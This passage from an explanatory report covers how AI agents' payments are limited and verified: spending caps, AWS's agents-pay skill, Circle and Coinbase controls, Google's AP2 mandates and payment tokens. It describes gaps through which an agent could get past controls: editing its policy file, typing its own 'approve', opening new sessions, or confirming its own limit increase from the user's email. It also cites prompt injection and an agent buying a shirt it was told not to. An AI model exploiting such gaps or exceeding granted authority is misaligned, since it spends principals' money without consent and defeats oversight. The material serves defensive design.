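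A principal can also approve several payments together. For the competitor report, the agent could ask for "up to 50 lookups from this data service, at no more than $0.40 each and $20 in total, for this report, until 6 p.m." Without the seller's name, the agent could buy from anyone, and without an end time, the permission could outlast the report. If the payments are for different things, the principal should be able to reject one without rejecting them all.

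Some coding agents ask the user to approve a whole plan. Anthropic found that Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people review plans more carefully, although a plan also contains more to disagree with. For a task that needs paid data, the agent could list the expected purchases and their total cost in the plan.

An "always allow" button removes more questions but is riskier. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) criticises this option for quietly widening what the agent may do. It is still popular. Anthropic reported that 62% of Claude Code users had either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports of agents mishandling files and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them.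 Some of those users had turned prompts off to avoid answering hundreds in a session. A payment version of the button should at least state an amount, a seller and an end date.

An automated reviewer can also decide which requests a person sees. Claude Code's reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something. In an early test on 52 real cases where the agent had gone too far, the reviewer missed 17%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A reviewer that handles payments could make the same mistake by treating approval of a $0.40 lookup as approval of a $40 subscription. Ordinary software can prevent this error by comparing the amount, payee and type of charge with what the user approved.

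## Spending limits and where they are enforced

A principal who doesn't want to answer every payment request can set spending limits in advance. Ordinary software can then refuse any payment outside them, however confidently the model predicts that the principal would agree. The protection this gives depends on what counts toward the limits and who can change or avoid them.

### Kinds of limit

Each kind of limit leaves something open, so most systems combine several:

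| Limit | Example for the competitor report | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Per payment | At most $1 for any purchase | A hundred $0.40 lookups, for $40 |
| Per task | $20 in total for this report | One $20 purchase from the wrong seller |
| Per period | $10 a week | A fresh $10 every week, even if the principal has forgotten the agent |
| By payee | Only the data service's wallet address | Any number of purchases from that service |
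| By asset and network | Only USDC on the Base network | Any amount of USDC |
| By expiry | No payments after 6 p.m. | Any amount before 6 p.m. |

A spending limit differs from an approval threshold, above which the agent has to ask. A principal could let the agent pay up to $1 without asking, require approval between $1 and $50, and rule out anything larger.

A wallet has no information about which task a payment belongs to, so a per-task limit has to be set on a substitute, often a session, which is a temporary budget with an expiry time. If an agent works on two reports in the same session, the first report could use up the money for the second.

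### Where a limit can live

A principal or developer can put the same $5 limit in any of four places:

| Location | How it works | Who could override it |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | The model reads "spend no more than $5" and keeps count | The model, by mistake, or anyone whose text it reads |
| The client library | Code on the agent's side compares the price with the limit before it asks for a signature | The developer, or an agent that can edit the code or pay without it |
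| The wallet or signing service | The service that holds the key refuses to sign | The account's administrator, the provider, or an agent with the administrator's login |
| A blockchain contract | A program on the blockchain checks the limit when the money moves | The principal who granted the permission, or anyone able to change the contract |

The prompt is the weakest place to enforce a spending limit. A model may lose count of its spending during a long task, and it is open to prompt injection, in which a stranger plants text in a web page to make the agent follow their instructions. The text could claim that the principal has raised the limit. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns developers in its payment tool *agents-pay* that "An instruction to a model is not an access control".

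Telling the model its budget is still useful because it can't plan without one. An agent that knows it has $5 can choose the twelve most useful lookups rather than spend the money on the first twelve it finds.

Blockchain limits vary a good deal among themselves. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of blockchain payments between agents, divide a payment into discovery, authorisation, execution and accounting. Spending limits belong to authorisation, and the survey describes three ways to enforce them:

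- A contract stands between the agent and the money and permits only certain actions.
- A token allowance lets another address take tokens up to a fixed total.
- A programmable wallet runs its own checks before each transaction.

Zhang and colleagues also sort limits by how much they can express. The simplest control only which functions an agent may call. Others control the details of a transaction, such as its amount. The most expressive depend on context and history, for example by capping total spending or the number of payments in an hour.

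Even with these limits, a contract cannot check why the agent is paying. It can confirm that 0.40 USDC is going to an approved address, but not that the report needs the figures. Zhang and colleagues list misuse under valid authorisation among the field's unsolved problems.

### AWS's agents-pay in detail

AgentCore payments is an AWS service that lets agents pay for web content and tools. It left its trial phase on 18 August 2026, according to AWS's *AgentCore payments is now generally available in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026). The agents-pay skill is a folder of instructions and code that lets an existing agent, such as a coding assistant, make x402 payments through the service.

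A payment takes these steps:

1. A human connects the wallet in a separate terminal, so that the agent never handles the wallet provider's credentials.
2. The human writes a policy file with a maximum price per payment and the permitted networks, tokens and payees. Until this file exists, the code refuses every payment.
3. The human creates a session with a budget and an expiry, and has to type "approve" to confirm it. In AWS's example, the session has $1.00 and lasts sixty minutes.
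4. The agent runs the skill's fetch command with a web address.
5. The code loads the policy, checks the address and requests the page. If the answer is a 402, the code compares the terms with the policy.
6. If the terms pass, the code asks AgentCore to pay. AgentCore checks the session's budget before it has the payment signed.
7. The agent gets a receipt or a refusal.

AWS's example policy allows at most $0.05 per payment, so the code would reject the $0.40 lookup for the competitor report. If the human raised the per-payment cap to $0.40, the $1.00 session limit would cover two lookups, and AgentCore would reject the third.

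The budget limits spending only if the agent can't give itself a new one. AWS's *IAM roles for AgentCore payments* therefore assigns creating sessions and making payments to separate roles. The role that creates sessions is explicitly denied permission to make payments. The agent's role can make payments and read the session's status, but it can't create a session. AWS warns developers not to combine these permissions, because an agent that had used up its $1.00 could then keep opening new sessions to spend more.

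AWS's *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*, written during the trial phase, describes a further control for the wallet's owner, who first funds the wallet and then separately gives the agent permission to spend the money. The owner can withdraw that permission through the wallet provider at any time.

#### What happens after a refusal

The skill's command returns one exit code for a refusal and another for an unexpected failure, so the software running the agent can tell them apart. AWS instructs the agent to report the reason and stop after a refusal. The agent must not fetch the page with a different tool, retry the same request, or ask the user to raise the limit just so it can continue automatically. Only a human can change the outcome, by editing the policy or approving a new session.

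The reasons are deliberately vague. If the message specified which rule the payment broke, a hostile seller could work out the limits by repeatedly changing its terms until the message changed. But the vagueness may also leave the agent unable to tell its principal whether the price or the payee was the problem.

The skill also restricts what the agent can buy. It refuses requests that carry a body of data, because the agent could use the body to send private information to a stranger. That would rule out the courier booking if the courier's website expects the parcel details in the body. The agent sees only the type, size and digital fingerprint of the content it pays for, because the content may include planted instructions. For the competitor report, a second model with no payment or network tools would have to read the prices.

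#### Gaps that AWS admits

The policy file applies only to payments that go through the skill's code. An agent that can run any command under the same AWS credentials could load a payment library itself, or edit the policy file if its account owns that file. The session's budget and the wallet's balance would still limit the loss. AWS recommends limiting the agent to registered tools or running the signing software separately.

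AWS's integrations for agent frameworks make payments without the skill's policy check. Some programs that run agents also ignore the skill's list of permitted tools. An agent working in the user's own interactive terminal could also type the required "approve" itself. AWS says the separation of roles is the only control that works regardless of what the code does.

AWS's *Build OpenClaw agents that transact with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* describes a version for OpenClaw, an AI assistant that runs on the user's own devices. This version can show the agent up to 10 KiB of purchased text, marked as untrusted. According to the post, the design limits what a manipulated agent can spend but doesn't prevent prompt injection. If the human has allowed payments to any payee, a malicious seller could still collect a $1.00 budget in twenty payments of five cents. The post also warns that the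 agent might buy the same thing twice if identical requests are sent at the same moment.

AWS's general documentation is less strict than the skill. The budget is optional in *Create a payment session*, so a developer could create a session with only an expiry time. The page also offers a setting that automatically creates or reuses a session with a default limit, and it recommends another AWS skill that lets an AI coding agent create sessions. These shortcuts save time during development, but in a live system they could remove the human approval that agents-pay depends on.

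### Defaults and exceptions

Two wallets may both advertise a spending cap but protect the principal to very different degrees, partly because their defaults differ. Coinbase's *SpendControls* lists the limits available in its client library, but all of them are optional, so a developer who sets none gets no cap. The controls exist only in Coinbase's TypeScript software, not its Python version, according to Coinbase's *Configure Your x402 Client*.

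Circle, the company behind USDC, applies a limit of 100 USDC a month when nobody has set one. This is a sensible precaution, though an agent could still spend the whole amount in one payment or buy the $40 subscription twice. A user who sets a custom limit has to choose a cap per transaction, per day, per week and per month. Circle doesn't support these policies on test networks, so a developer can't try them with worthless tokens first.

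#### Caps that cover one asset

Coinbase's example caps spending at 10,000 units of USDC (one cent) per payment and 50,000 units (five cents) in any 24 hours. Both caps name USDC, so they don't apply to payments in other assets. If the wallet also holds another dollar token that the client can pay with, a seller could ask for $50 of it and neither cap would stop the payment. This gap exists because the example restricts the network but not the asset.

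A developer could leave the asset out of the per-payment cap, which then applies to every token by its raw number of units. But dollar tokens can divide a dollar into different numbers of units. For one with two decimal places, 10,000 units is $100. It is safer to keep the cap in USDC and add a list that allows no other asset.

#### What "per week" means

MetaMask's *Recurring x402 payments* shows developers how to request an allowance of 10 USDC a week for 30 days. Once the user grants it in their wallet, the agent can pay any x402 service up to the weekly cap. The allowance renews each week, so an agent stuck in a loop would stop at 10 USDC but start wasting money again when the next week begins.

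A 30-day permission with a weekly allowance of 10 USDC runs into a fifth week. If the agent gets the full allowance for that week too, it can spend 50 USDC before the permission expires, not 40. It could also spend 10 USDC in the last minute of one week and 10 more in the first minute of the next. Coinbase's rolling cumulative cap prevents this back-to-back spending because it always counts what was spent over the preceding period.

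#### Payments that avoid the check

Circle checks only requests that go through its service. Some blockchain transactions begin with an approval, which creates a token allowance of the kind Zhang and colleagues describe. Circle counts the full allowance towards the limit when the agent submits the approval. But a new limit doesn't cancel old allowances, and the approved address can spend from them without going through Circle. If an agent had approved 500 USDC for a trading contract before its principal set a $20 limit, the contract could still take up to 500 USDC from the wallet.

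To change a limit, the user has to enter a one-time code that Circle emails them. This stops an agent from raising its own limit if it can run Circle's commands but can't read the email. Many personal assistants can read their user's email, though, and one with access to this inbox could confirm its own increase. The user also has to reset an old limit before setting a new one, and the 100 USDC default seems to apply in between. A user lowering a $20 limit to $10 should therefore pause the agent first.

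### Limits on a sequence of payments

Cloudflare announced a wallet product for agents in 2026. The owner gives each agent a separate wallet with an allowance, a list of approved merchants and a maximum transaction size. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402*, customers could only reserve a name at launch, and funding and payments were due to follow in the coming months.

InfoQ criticises these controls, and those of other providers, for testing each payment against a fixed limit without considering how payments relate to one another. A company might want rules such as these:

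- Look up each vendor in the company's approved catalogue before paying it.
- Don't buy the same item from two vendors less than an hour apart.
- Ask a human before buying from any merchant for the first time.

InfoQ slightly overstates the problem, because an allowance does connect payments. What an agent spends in the morning reduces what it can spend in the afternoon. A merchant list can also approximate the rule about first purchases, since the wallet refuses an unknown seller until a human adds it. But a spending total tracks only money, so if the agent bought the same pricing figures from two services for $0.40 each, the wallet would register two small payments to approved merchants. To catch the duplicate, the developer would need a record of what each payment was for, which a standard x402 receipt doesn't provide.

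InfoQ's article includes no reply from the providers. Of the systems described here, AWS's comes closest to a richer set of rules. AWS's post on guardrails recommends pairing the session's budget with a separate policy engine, which checks the agent's identity, the tool and its parameters before each call. As AWS describes it, the engine evaluates one request at a time, so the developer would have to supply any history. Zhang and colleagues say programmable wallets can already take history into account, so the limitation seems to lie more in the products than in the technology.

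### Two payments at the same time

InfoQ also notes that Cloudflare hadn't published how its allowance works when an agent makes several payments at once. Even a correct limit can fail then. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a finance director who lets a purchasing agent pay approved cloud vendors up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. With $5,000 left for the month, the agent submits two $4,000 payments at the same moment.

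| Stage | Without a reservation | With a reservation |
|---|---|---|
| First payment's check | $5,000 is left, so it passes | $5,000 is left, so it passes and the software sets aside $4,000 |
| Second payment's check | $5,000 still appears to be left, so it passes | Only $1,000 is left, so it fails |
| Money spent | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| Position against the limit | $3,000 over | $1,000 left |

The remedy is a reservation ledger, a record of money that the agent has committed but not yet paid. The software calculates

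available = limit − spent − reserved

Before the first payment, the balance is $25,000 − $20,000 − $0 = $5,000. Once the ledger has reserved $4,000, the balance is $1,000. The software has to check the balance and make the reservation in a single step, as the server in Choo's draft does.

The software moves the reserved amount to spent if the payment succeeds and makes it available again if the payment fails. AWS, for example, deducts the price from the session's budget before signing and restores the money if signing fails. Coinbase also reserves the amount first and keeps it reserved if the outcome is unclear. This is safer than releasing money that may have been spent, although a series of timeouts could leave an agent with no budget when it has spent very little.

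Reservations can also hold up other work. In the system that Blackburn and colleagues propose, the software reserves the money before it asks a human to approve a large payment. If the human takes a day to answer, nothing else can use that part of the budget for a day, so reservations need an expiry time.

A client library that enforces a spending limit can reserve money only for the payments it handles. If a company runs ten copies of an agent and each keeps its own ledger, the copies could spend a total of $200 under a $20 limit. The copies need to share one ledger, or the company can enforce the limit in the wallet they all use.

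A blockchain contract can also avoid the problem, because the blockchain processes transactions in order. If the contract updates its total with each transfer, the second $4,000 transfer fails. But the agent may already have signed both payments, so the second seller could do the work and then find that it can't collect the money.

Blackburn and colleagues work for ChainIT, which sells identity and payment services, and their paper describes a design without testing it. But the $8,000 error could occur in any system that checks a balance before recording the payment.

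#### Why one approval doesn't raise the limit

Later in the same example, the agent proposes to pay $50,000 to a new vendor. This is ten times its $5,000 limit, so Jane and a second authorised person must both approve the exact payment. Blackburn and colleagues treat this approval as permission for that payment only. The agent's limits stay at $5,000 and $25,000, and the software checks the next payment against them.

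Jane and her colleague considered one vendor and one amount. If their approval also raised the agent's limit to $50,000, the agent could pay the same sum to someone else the next day without asking. A dishonest seller could then look for a plausible large purchase to show Jane, since her approval would make later ones easier.

Anyone who approves an exception also needs the authority to do so. Jane can approve vendor payments up to $100,000 but needs a second approver above $25,000. An employee with a $1,000 approval limit can't make the $50,000 payment valid by clicking "approve".

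Simpler wallets may have no way to make an exception to a spending cap. If a principal wants the $40 subscription but the agent's cap is $1, they may have to raise the cap and remember to lower it again. It would be safer to buy the subscription themselves, or to use a one-time card like the ones Stripe's Link issues after an approval.

### A test of spending limits

In *APEX*, Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues (2026) tested spending limits on a small web service they built. The service answers with a 402 and simulates UPI, India's instant bank-payment system. A script, not a language model, sent the requests, and no real money moved.

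The researchers compared free access, payment without spending limits, and payment with limits of $10 per request and $100 a day. They ran six scenarios on each version and reported 360 requests in total, although the scenario sizes they list add up to 390. The two paid versions spent these amounts:

| Scenario | Without limits | With limits |
|---|---|---|
| Normal use | $200 | $100 |
| Overspending | $150 | $100 |
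| Reuse of an old payment token | $100 | $100 |
| Forged payment tokens | $0 | $0 |
| Tokens used before they expire | $50 | $50 |
| Repeated attempts at one payment | $50 | $50 |
| Total | $550 | $400 |

The limits reduced spending by 27.3%. Each request cost $10, so the $100 limit allowed ten requests and blocked the rest, which caused half of the requests in the normal scenario to fail. The result confirms that the software applied the cap, but it doesn't estimate what a company would save, and the researchers didn't measure whether the blocked purchases were worth making.

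The service also blocked all 20 attempts to reuse a payment token and all 20 forged tokens. The version without spending limits blocked them too, so the token checks were responsible. In normal use, the average response took 87 milliseconds with limits and 107 without. The limits caused no visible delay, although refused requests end early and lower the average.

Uddin and colleagues give a short proof that spending can never exceed the budget, assuming the software checks the limit before it completes a payment. Blackburn and colleagues' example shows why that check isn't enough. APEX counts only completed payments toward the day's spending, so, as the paper describes it, two $10 requests that arrived together with $10 left could both pass. The researchers acknowledge that their single-machine test doesn't reproduce competition between requests on a larger system, and they leave that for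 future work.

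## Signed records of what the human approved

A seller or bank usually can't see an agent's spending limits. It receives the same valid card number or wallet signature whether the principal wanted the purchase or the agent misread its instructions. Until recently, a person placed each order. Birch (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, asks merchants how they will know who placed their next one.

Several payment systems use a mandate, a digitally signed record of what the principal allowed the agent to buy. The seller and the bank can check a purchase against the mandate before any money moves, and keep the mandate as evidence. Simpler systems build a few limits into the payment credential itself.

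### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and contributed it in April 2026 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group known for passkeys, which replace passwords. According to the FIDO Alliance (2026), members from Mastercard and Visa chair the working group that will develop AP2 further. Google released version 0.2 when it contributed the protocol, and the FIDO Alliance describes support for purchases made in the user's absence as a main addition.

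The types of mandate have changed since the launch. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* describes intent, cart and payment mandates. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has only two types. A checkout mandate covers what the agent buys, and a payment mandate covers how it pays. Either can be "open", with rules for a purchase the agent has yet to find, or "closed", for one specific purchase.

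AP2 calls the principal the user and divides the work among five roles, though one company can play several:

| Role | Job |
|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds the product and assembles the purchase |
| Trusted surface | Shows the user the terms and obtains consent |
| Merchant | Signs the checkout and confirms that the agent may buy these items |
| Credential provider | Confirms that the agent may use this card or account; often a digital wallet |
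| Merchant payment processor | Confirms that the payment credential is for this checkout, then processes the payment |

The trusted surface must not use a language model. AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every model as a potential attacker.

#### When the user is present

A user who is available approves the finished purchase:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs a checkout with the items and price.
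2. The agent prepares both mandates and passes them to the trusted surface.
3. The trusted surface shows them to the user, who confirms with a fingerprint, for example. It then signs them.
4. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token.
5. The merchant compares the checkout mandate with the checkout it signed and starts the payment.
6. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

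Both mandates contain a hash of the merchant's checkout. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the content. If the merchant raised the price after step 3, the hashes would no longer match. *AP2 Mandates*, which fits AP2 into the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), also requires the checkout mandate to include the merchant's own signature, so neither side can easily deny the terms later.

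AP2 acknowledges that an ordinary online checkout can often replace this procedure, since the user is there to approve the purchase anyway. Mandates are more useful when the user is away.

#### When the user is away

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets near the stage, for no more than $1,000, as soon as they go on sale. The agent tells the user how it has interpreted the request. If the user agrees, the trusted surface signs open mandates that contain the conditions and the agent's public key. Including the key prevents other agents from using the mandates. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish the task.

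When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it writes closed mandates and signs them with its own key. AP2 suggests that ordinary code check each closed mandate and then sign it, so the model doesn't have access to the key. The merchant and the credential provider each receive an open mandate with the matching closed one and compare the two.

The merchant checks the items, while the credential provider checks the amount, payee and date. The merchant therefore doesn't need to know the user's maximum price. This helps the user, because a seller who knew the maximum would have little reason to charge less. The user could lose this advantage if the merchant processes its own payments, as AP2 allows.

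This division also means the credential provider doesn't normally see what the user is buying. Only the merchant, which profits from the sale, checks the items before payment. A dishonest merchant could skip the check, though later comparing the two mandates with the checkout would reveal any mismatch.

#### When the user has to come back

A merchant can require the user to confirm a purchase if it isn't sure it can meet the request, for instance because the request doesn't name a specific product. A bank may also ask for an identity check, as it can with any online card payment.

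Developers can add their own conditions to a mandate, but a merchant or credential provider that doesn't recognise a condition must treat it as unmet. It returns the error "unresolved_constraint", and the agent can then ask the user to approve the finished purchase directly. If the purchase plainly breaks a condition, the error is "invalid_mandate", which ends that attempt.

### Running shoes as a signed rule

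Suppose a user tells an agent on Monday, "Running shoes under $120, this week." AP2 has no standard rule for a category such as running shoes. Its item rule lists products by ID, so the agent has to pick the acceptable pairs, in the right size, before the user signs. If a better pair comes out on Wednesday, the mandate won't cover it.

| The user's words | The signed rule | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
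| "running shoes" | One item from a list of product IDs | Merchant |
| "under $120" | A final amount of at most 11999 cents, in US dollars | Credential provider and, where one is involved, the card network |
| "this week" | A payment date from 7 to 13 December | Credential provider and, where one is involved, the card network |

The maximum is 11999 because AP2 accepts an amount equal to the limit. AP2 defines the limit in cents, but one example in its documentation uses 100.50, which looks like dollars. A developer who followed that example and entered 120 to mean $120 would cap the purchase at $1.20.

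The $115 pair passes if it is on the list and the shop adds nothing to the price. With 8% sales tax, the total would be $124.20 and the credential provider would reject it.

The $115 pair with $15 shipping also fails, because the final amount is $130. The user may well have meant $120 before shipping, in which case the rule has blocked a purchase they wanted. AP2's standard rules can't express that limit, because they cap the final amount and not the price of an item. A developer could write a custom rule, but a credential provider that didn't recognise it would send the agent back to the user. The agent could also look for a listed pair with free shipping, or ask the user to approve $130.

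Suppose the pair with a subscription costs $115 and comes with a running-club membership that is free for a month and then $10 a month. If the checkout lists the membership as a separate item, the purchase fails because the rule allows exactly one item. But if the shop includes the membership in the shoe's terms, the checkout passes every check because it has one approved item and a total of $115.

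The later $10 charges would still lack a mandate. AP2 lets an agent reuse a payment mandate if the user signs a separate rule that sets a frequency and a maximum number of uses, but this user didn't sign one. A credential provider that limited its token to the first payment could refuse the charges, but the shop might still claim the user owes the money under the contract.

AP2's payment rules could also record the batch approval for the competitor report, with limits of $0.40 per lookup, 50 uses and $20 in total. Whoever checked the payments would have to keep track of the number of uses and the total spent.

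### What the signature proves

A valid signature on a mandate shows that someone approved the recorded terms and that nobody has changed them since, but those terms may not match what the user meant.

Suppose the user in the shoe example has a road race on Sunday. The agent lists trail shoes, which are also running shoes, and pays on Friday for a pair that arrives the following Tuesday. The item, amount and payment date all fit the rule. The user wanted road shoes in time for the race, but AP2 has no standard rule for a delivery date, and "this week" became a limit on when the agent could pay.

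AP2's description of its approach as "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action" is somewhat overstated, because the agent still has to infer from a short sentence which products, dates and amounts belong in the mandate. The user can correct the mandate before signing, which is an improvement over having no record. But a person who glances at a list of product IDs on a phone could easily miss an unwanted item, such as a trail shoe.

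It also matters who signed. Under AP2, either the user signs with a digital credential from an outside issuer, such as a bank, or the company that provides the agent signs with its own key after obtaining the user's consent. The second arrangement is simpler, but the signature is then only the company's word that the user agreed, which is weaker evidence if the user's complaint is against that company. AP2 requires the company to keep the key away from the agent.

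Neither arrangement fully proves who was holding the phone. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, still treats it as unresolved who is really behind an agent's transaction and how anyone could confirm it.

### Payment tokens with limits

OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol has a simpler design. When a customer buys something in ChatGPT, OpenAI sends the card details to the merchant's payment provider with an "allowance" that limits their use. The provider returns a token, which OpenAI forwards to the merchant. Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* lists the limits: a maximum amount, a currency, one merchant, one checkout session and an expiry time. The protocol currently supports only one-time allowances.

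OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* uses the checkout total as its example of a maximum amount. For the $115 shoes, the token would therefore let that shop charge up to $115, but not another $15 for shipping. The token requires an existing checkout session, so the customer has to choose the shoes first and can't use it to approve "any of these pairs, this week".

Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes Stripe's version, the shared payment token, which never reveals the card number. The agent requests a token for a particular seller, and the fields in Stripe's *Create a SharedPaymentIssuedToken* set the currency, maximum amount and expiry. Adyen, another payment company, issues tokens with the same limits as the Agentic Commerce Protocol.

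These tokens are good at preventing overcharges, but they don't provide strong evidence that the user consented, because none of the listed limits includes the user's signature or instructions. A bank has to rely on OpenAI's own records to confirm that the user agreed.

#### Visa and Mastercard

The card networks issue tokens that work at more than one shop. In American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce*, Viraj Gupta of Stripe explains that Stripe obtains an "agentic network token" from Visa or Mastercard, "scoped to the customer's intent", and shares it with the agent. The agent can use it with any seller that accepts agentic payments on that network, and the network verifies and authorises each payment. This suits an agent that is still comparing shops. However, "intent" could mean anything from a spending cap to a list of products, and the precision of that limit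 matters more when the token works at many shops.

Mastercard also has a framework called Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google to work alongside AP2 and contributed to FIDO in April 2026. It is meant to give everyone involved in a payment the same record of what the user authorised.

Agent Pay for Machines is Mastercard's tool for payments by agents, including very small payments. According to Roberts, it is built on x402 and can use cards or stablecoins, depending on what the two sides agree. Because x402 has no field for a budget such as the granola-bar maker's $400, Mastercard would have to send the budget some other way. Roberts doesn't say whether it does or who would check the budget.

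| System | Limits that travel with the payment | Who verifies them |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 mandates | Items, merchants, amount, dates, total budget and number of uses, as the user chooses | Merchant for the items; credential provider, network and processor for the payment |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol token | Amount, currency, merchant, checkout session, expiry, one use | The payment provider that issued the token |
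| Stripe's shared payment token | Amount, currency, seller, expiry | Stripe |
| Visa and Mastercard agentic network tokens | The customer's "intent" | The card network |
| Agent Pay for Machines | Amount and payee, through x402 | Not specified in Roberts's account |

A merchant may have to support several of these. In *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026), PYMNTS expects that no single protocol will win. In *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, McConvey (2026) reports an effort to connect the three companies' systems. Translation between systems could lose some of the user's conditions. For example, an AP2 mandate can limit the purchase to certain shoes, but an Agentic Commerce Protocol token has no field for that, so another record would have to keep the list of allowed shoes.

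### The shirt nobody asked to buy

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026), an essay Fortune republished in August 2026, challenges the value of such records. Luitel imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The retailer has a record of an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task.

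This can happen because the user may have given the agent access to the shopping account weeks earlier. The access token still permits purchases, and the retailer cannot see the new instruction. The distinction between searching and buying matters to many people. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) cites a survey in which 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise a payment.

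Luitel argues that accountability needs five things and that AP2 provides some of them. The right-hand column below compares his list with AP2's specification:

| What Luitel asks for | What AP2 provides |
|---|---|
| A verifiable link between the user's account, the agent and the task | An open mandate linked to the agent's key, but no standard field for the original instruction |
| Limits specific to the task | Yes, if the user signs them |
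| A link between different companies' records | Hashes that connect the mandates, checkout and receipts |
| A check before each action | Checks at checkout and payment, not while the agent searches |
| Records that reveal later changes | Signed mandates and receipts, but no rules on how long to keep them or how to retrieve them |

Leaving out the user's instruction matters most when the agent has translated it badly. Luitel wants the agent's provider to keep the user's original words alongside the approved rule so that an investigator can compare them. In the shoe example, the original words would show that the user said "this week" without mentioning a payment date.

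Fortune's headline, that Google is "no help when it buys something you didn't approve", goes further than the essay. A retailer that required an AP2 mandate would refuse the order for the shirt, because the user never signed one. But retailers don't have to require one. UCP activates AP2 only when the business and the agent's platform both support it. AP2 also has an error for sellers that don't accept mandates, after which the agent can use an ordinary checkout. An agent with a saved password or an old access token could avoid AP2 altogether.

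Luitel is right that AP2 doesn't specify who bears the loss or how long companies must keep the evidence. The specification explicitly leaves retention and retrieval to others, though it suggests a future version could let companies look up a checkout mandate by its transaction ID.

In October, EMVCo, the technical body that manages the specifications for chip cards, released a draft framework for agents' card payments and asked for comments. PYMNTS reports that EMVCo's proposed "Intent Services" would let companies register what a consumer authorised and retrieve it before, during and after a transaction. That would address the retrieval problem for cards, but only if the agent's provider had registered the instruction.

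Legislation may also push companies in this direction. Luitel describes a US Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act, that would generally require agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. The bill would also direct the standards agency NIST to identify or develop ways to verify that a user delegated authority. But it would not expressly require a chain of evidence across all the companies involved in a purchase.

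### When one agent passes the task to another

A shopping agent may hand part of its work to other agents that may need to pay for things. According to AP2, its mandates could in principle support this, but version 0.2 leaves out delegation between agents.

The verification rules already offer some protection, because the seller and the credential provider must check a purchase against the rules in every open mandate in the chain. A helper therefore can't receive more authority than the first agent had. For example, if the first agent has a cap of $119.99 and gives a helper a cap of $80, the helper can spend up to $80, but if it gives the helper a cap of $200, the limit is still $119.99.

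These checks apply to each purchase separately. If the agent sent three helpers to different shops with the same shoe rule, each could buy a valid pair, and the user could end up with three pairs for as much as $359.97. AP2 tries to prevent duplicates by forbidding an agent to try again until it has a signed receipt showing that the first attempt was rejected. The three helpers would have to share these receipts for that rule to work. AP2 also allows a credential provider to reject duplicates, but doesn't require it to.

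Luitel proposes that every agent in the chain stay within the original limit and keep the same task reference, a random identifier that appears in each company's records. The reference would help an investigator find all three purchases, but someone would also have to count the purchases made under it to prevent them, the way a reservation ledger tracks money.

Luitel's rule for the shirt also forbids the agent to pass its permission to buy to anyone else. AP2 has no standard rule for that, but an open mandate works only with the key of the agent it names. Helper agents can therefore search but not buy, as long as the named agent doesn't share its key or sign for them without checking. For now, the safest arrangement is for helpers to report what they find and for one agent to make every purchase.

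## How agents have behaved when money was involved

A principal has less need for strict limits and signed records if agents already spend carefully. The evidence on whether they do comes mostly from controlled tests, plus a few public incidents and a very large record of x402 payments that is hard to interpret.

### Keeping to a stated budget

In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 models an x402 wallet and 80 tasks that required them to buy financial data. Each task came with a budget and a choice of sellers, and the agent had to submit an expense report. The researchers simulated the sellers, but the agents paid in real USDC, often a cent or less at a time.

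The three best models (Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra) failed one task each, while GPT-6 Luna failed 44. Models did best on the tasks that mainly tested buying within a budget, passing 93.8%. The researchers' breakdown of 175 failed runs doesn't list overspending as a main cause, but the task budget capped the data charges, so the agents may not have been able to overspend.

A data budget can also leave most of a task's cost uncapped. In a separate set of 76 research questions, Claude Fable 5.2 spent an average of $0.0068 per question on data, while running the model cost an average of $2.20. A principal who limited only the agent's purchases would have controlled less than 1% of the total.

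Price ceilings also work well in shopping. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, showed 16 models a shopper's history and a suitable product, and told them to handle the purchase. When the price was 20% above the shopper's stated ceiling, the models went ahead in only 0.4% of cases. Below the ceiling, they went ahead 91% to 99% of the time unless the instruction urged caution. The exact price made little difference, so with a $100 ceiling they would treat a $12 purchase and a $90 purchase almost the same way. A principal who sets a generous ceiling just to be safe could therefore get far more automatic purchases than expected.

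### Buying without asking

Fifteen people who played the shopper were much more cautious than the models. In the most favourable case, the product suited the shopper, had a normal price, could be returned and came with a description that answered their main concern. Even then, people would have let the agent buy automatically in only 26 of 63 judgements. In 33 they wanted it to ask first, and in the other four they didn't want it to buy at all.

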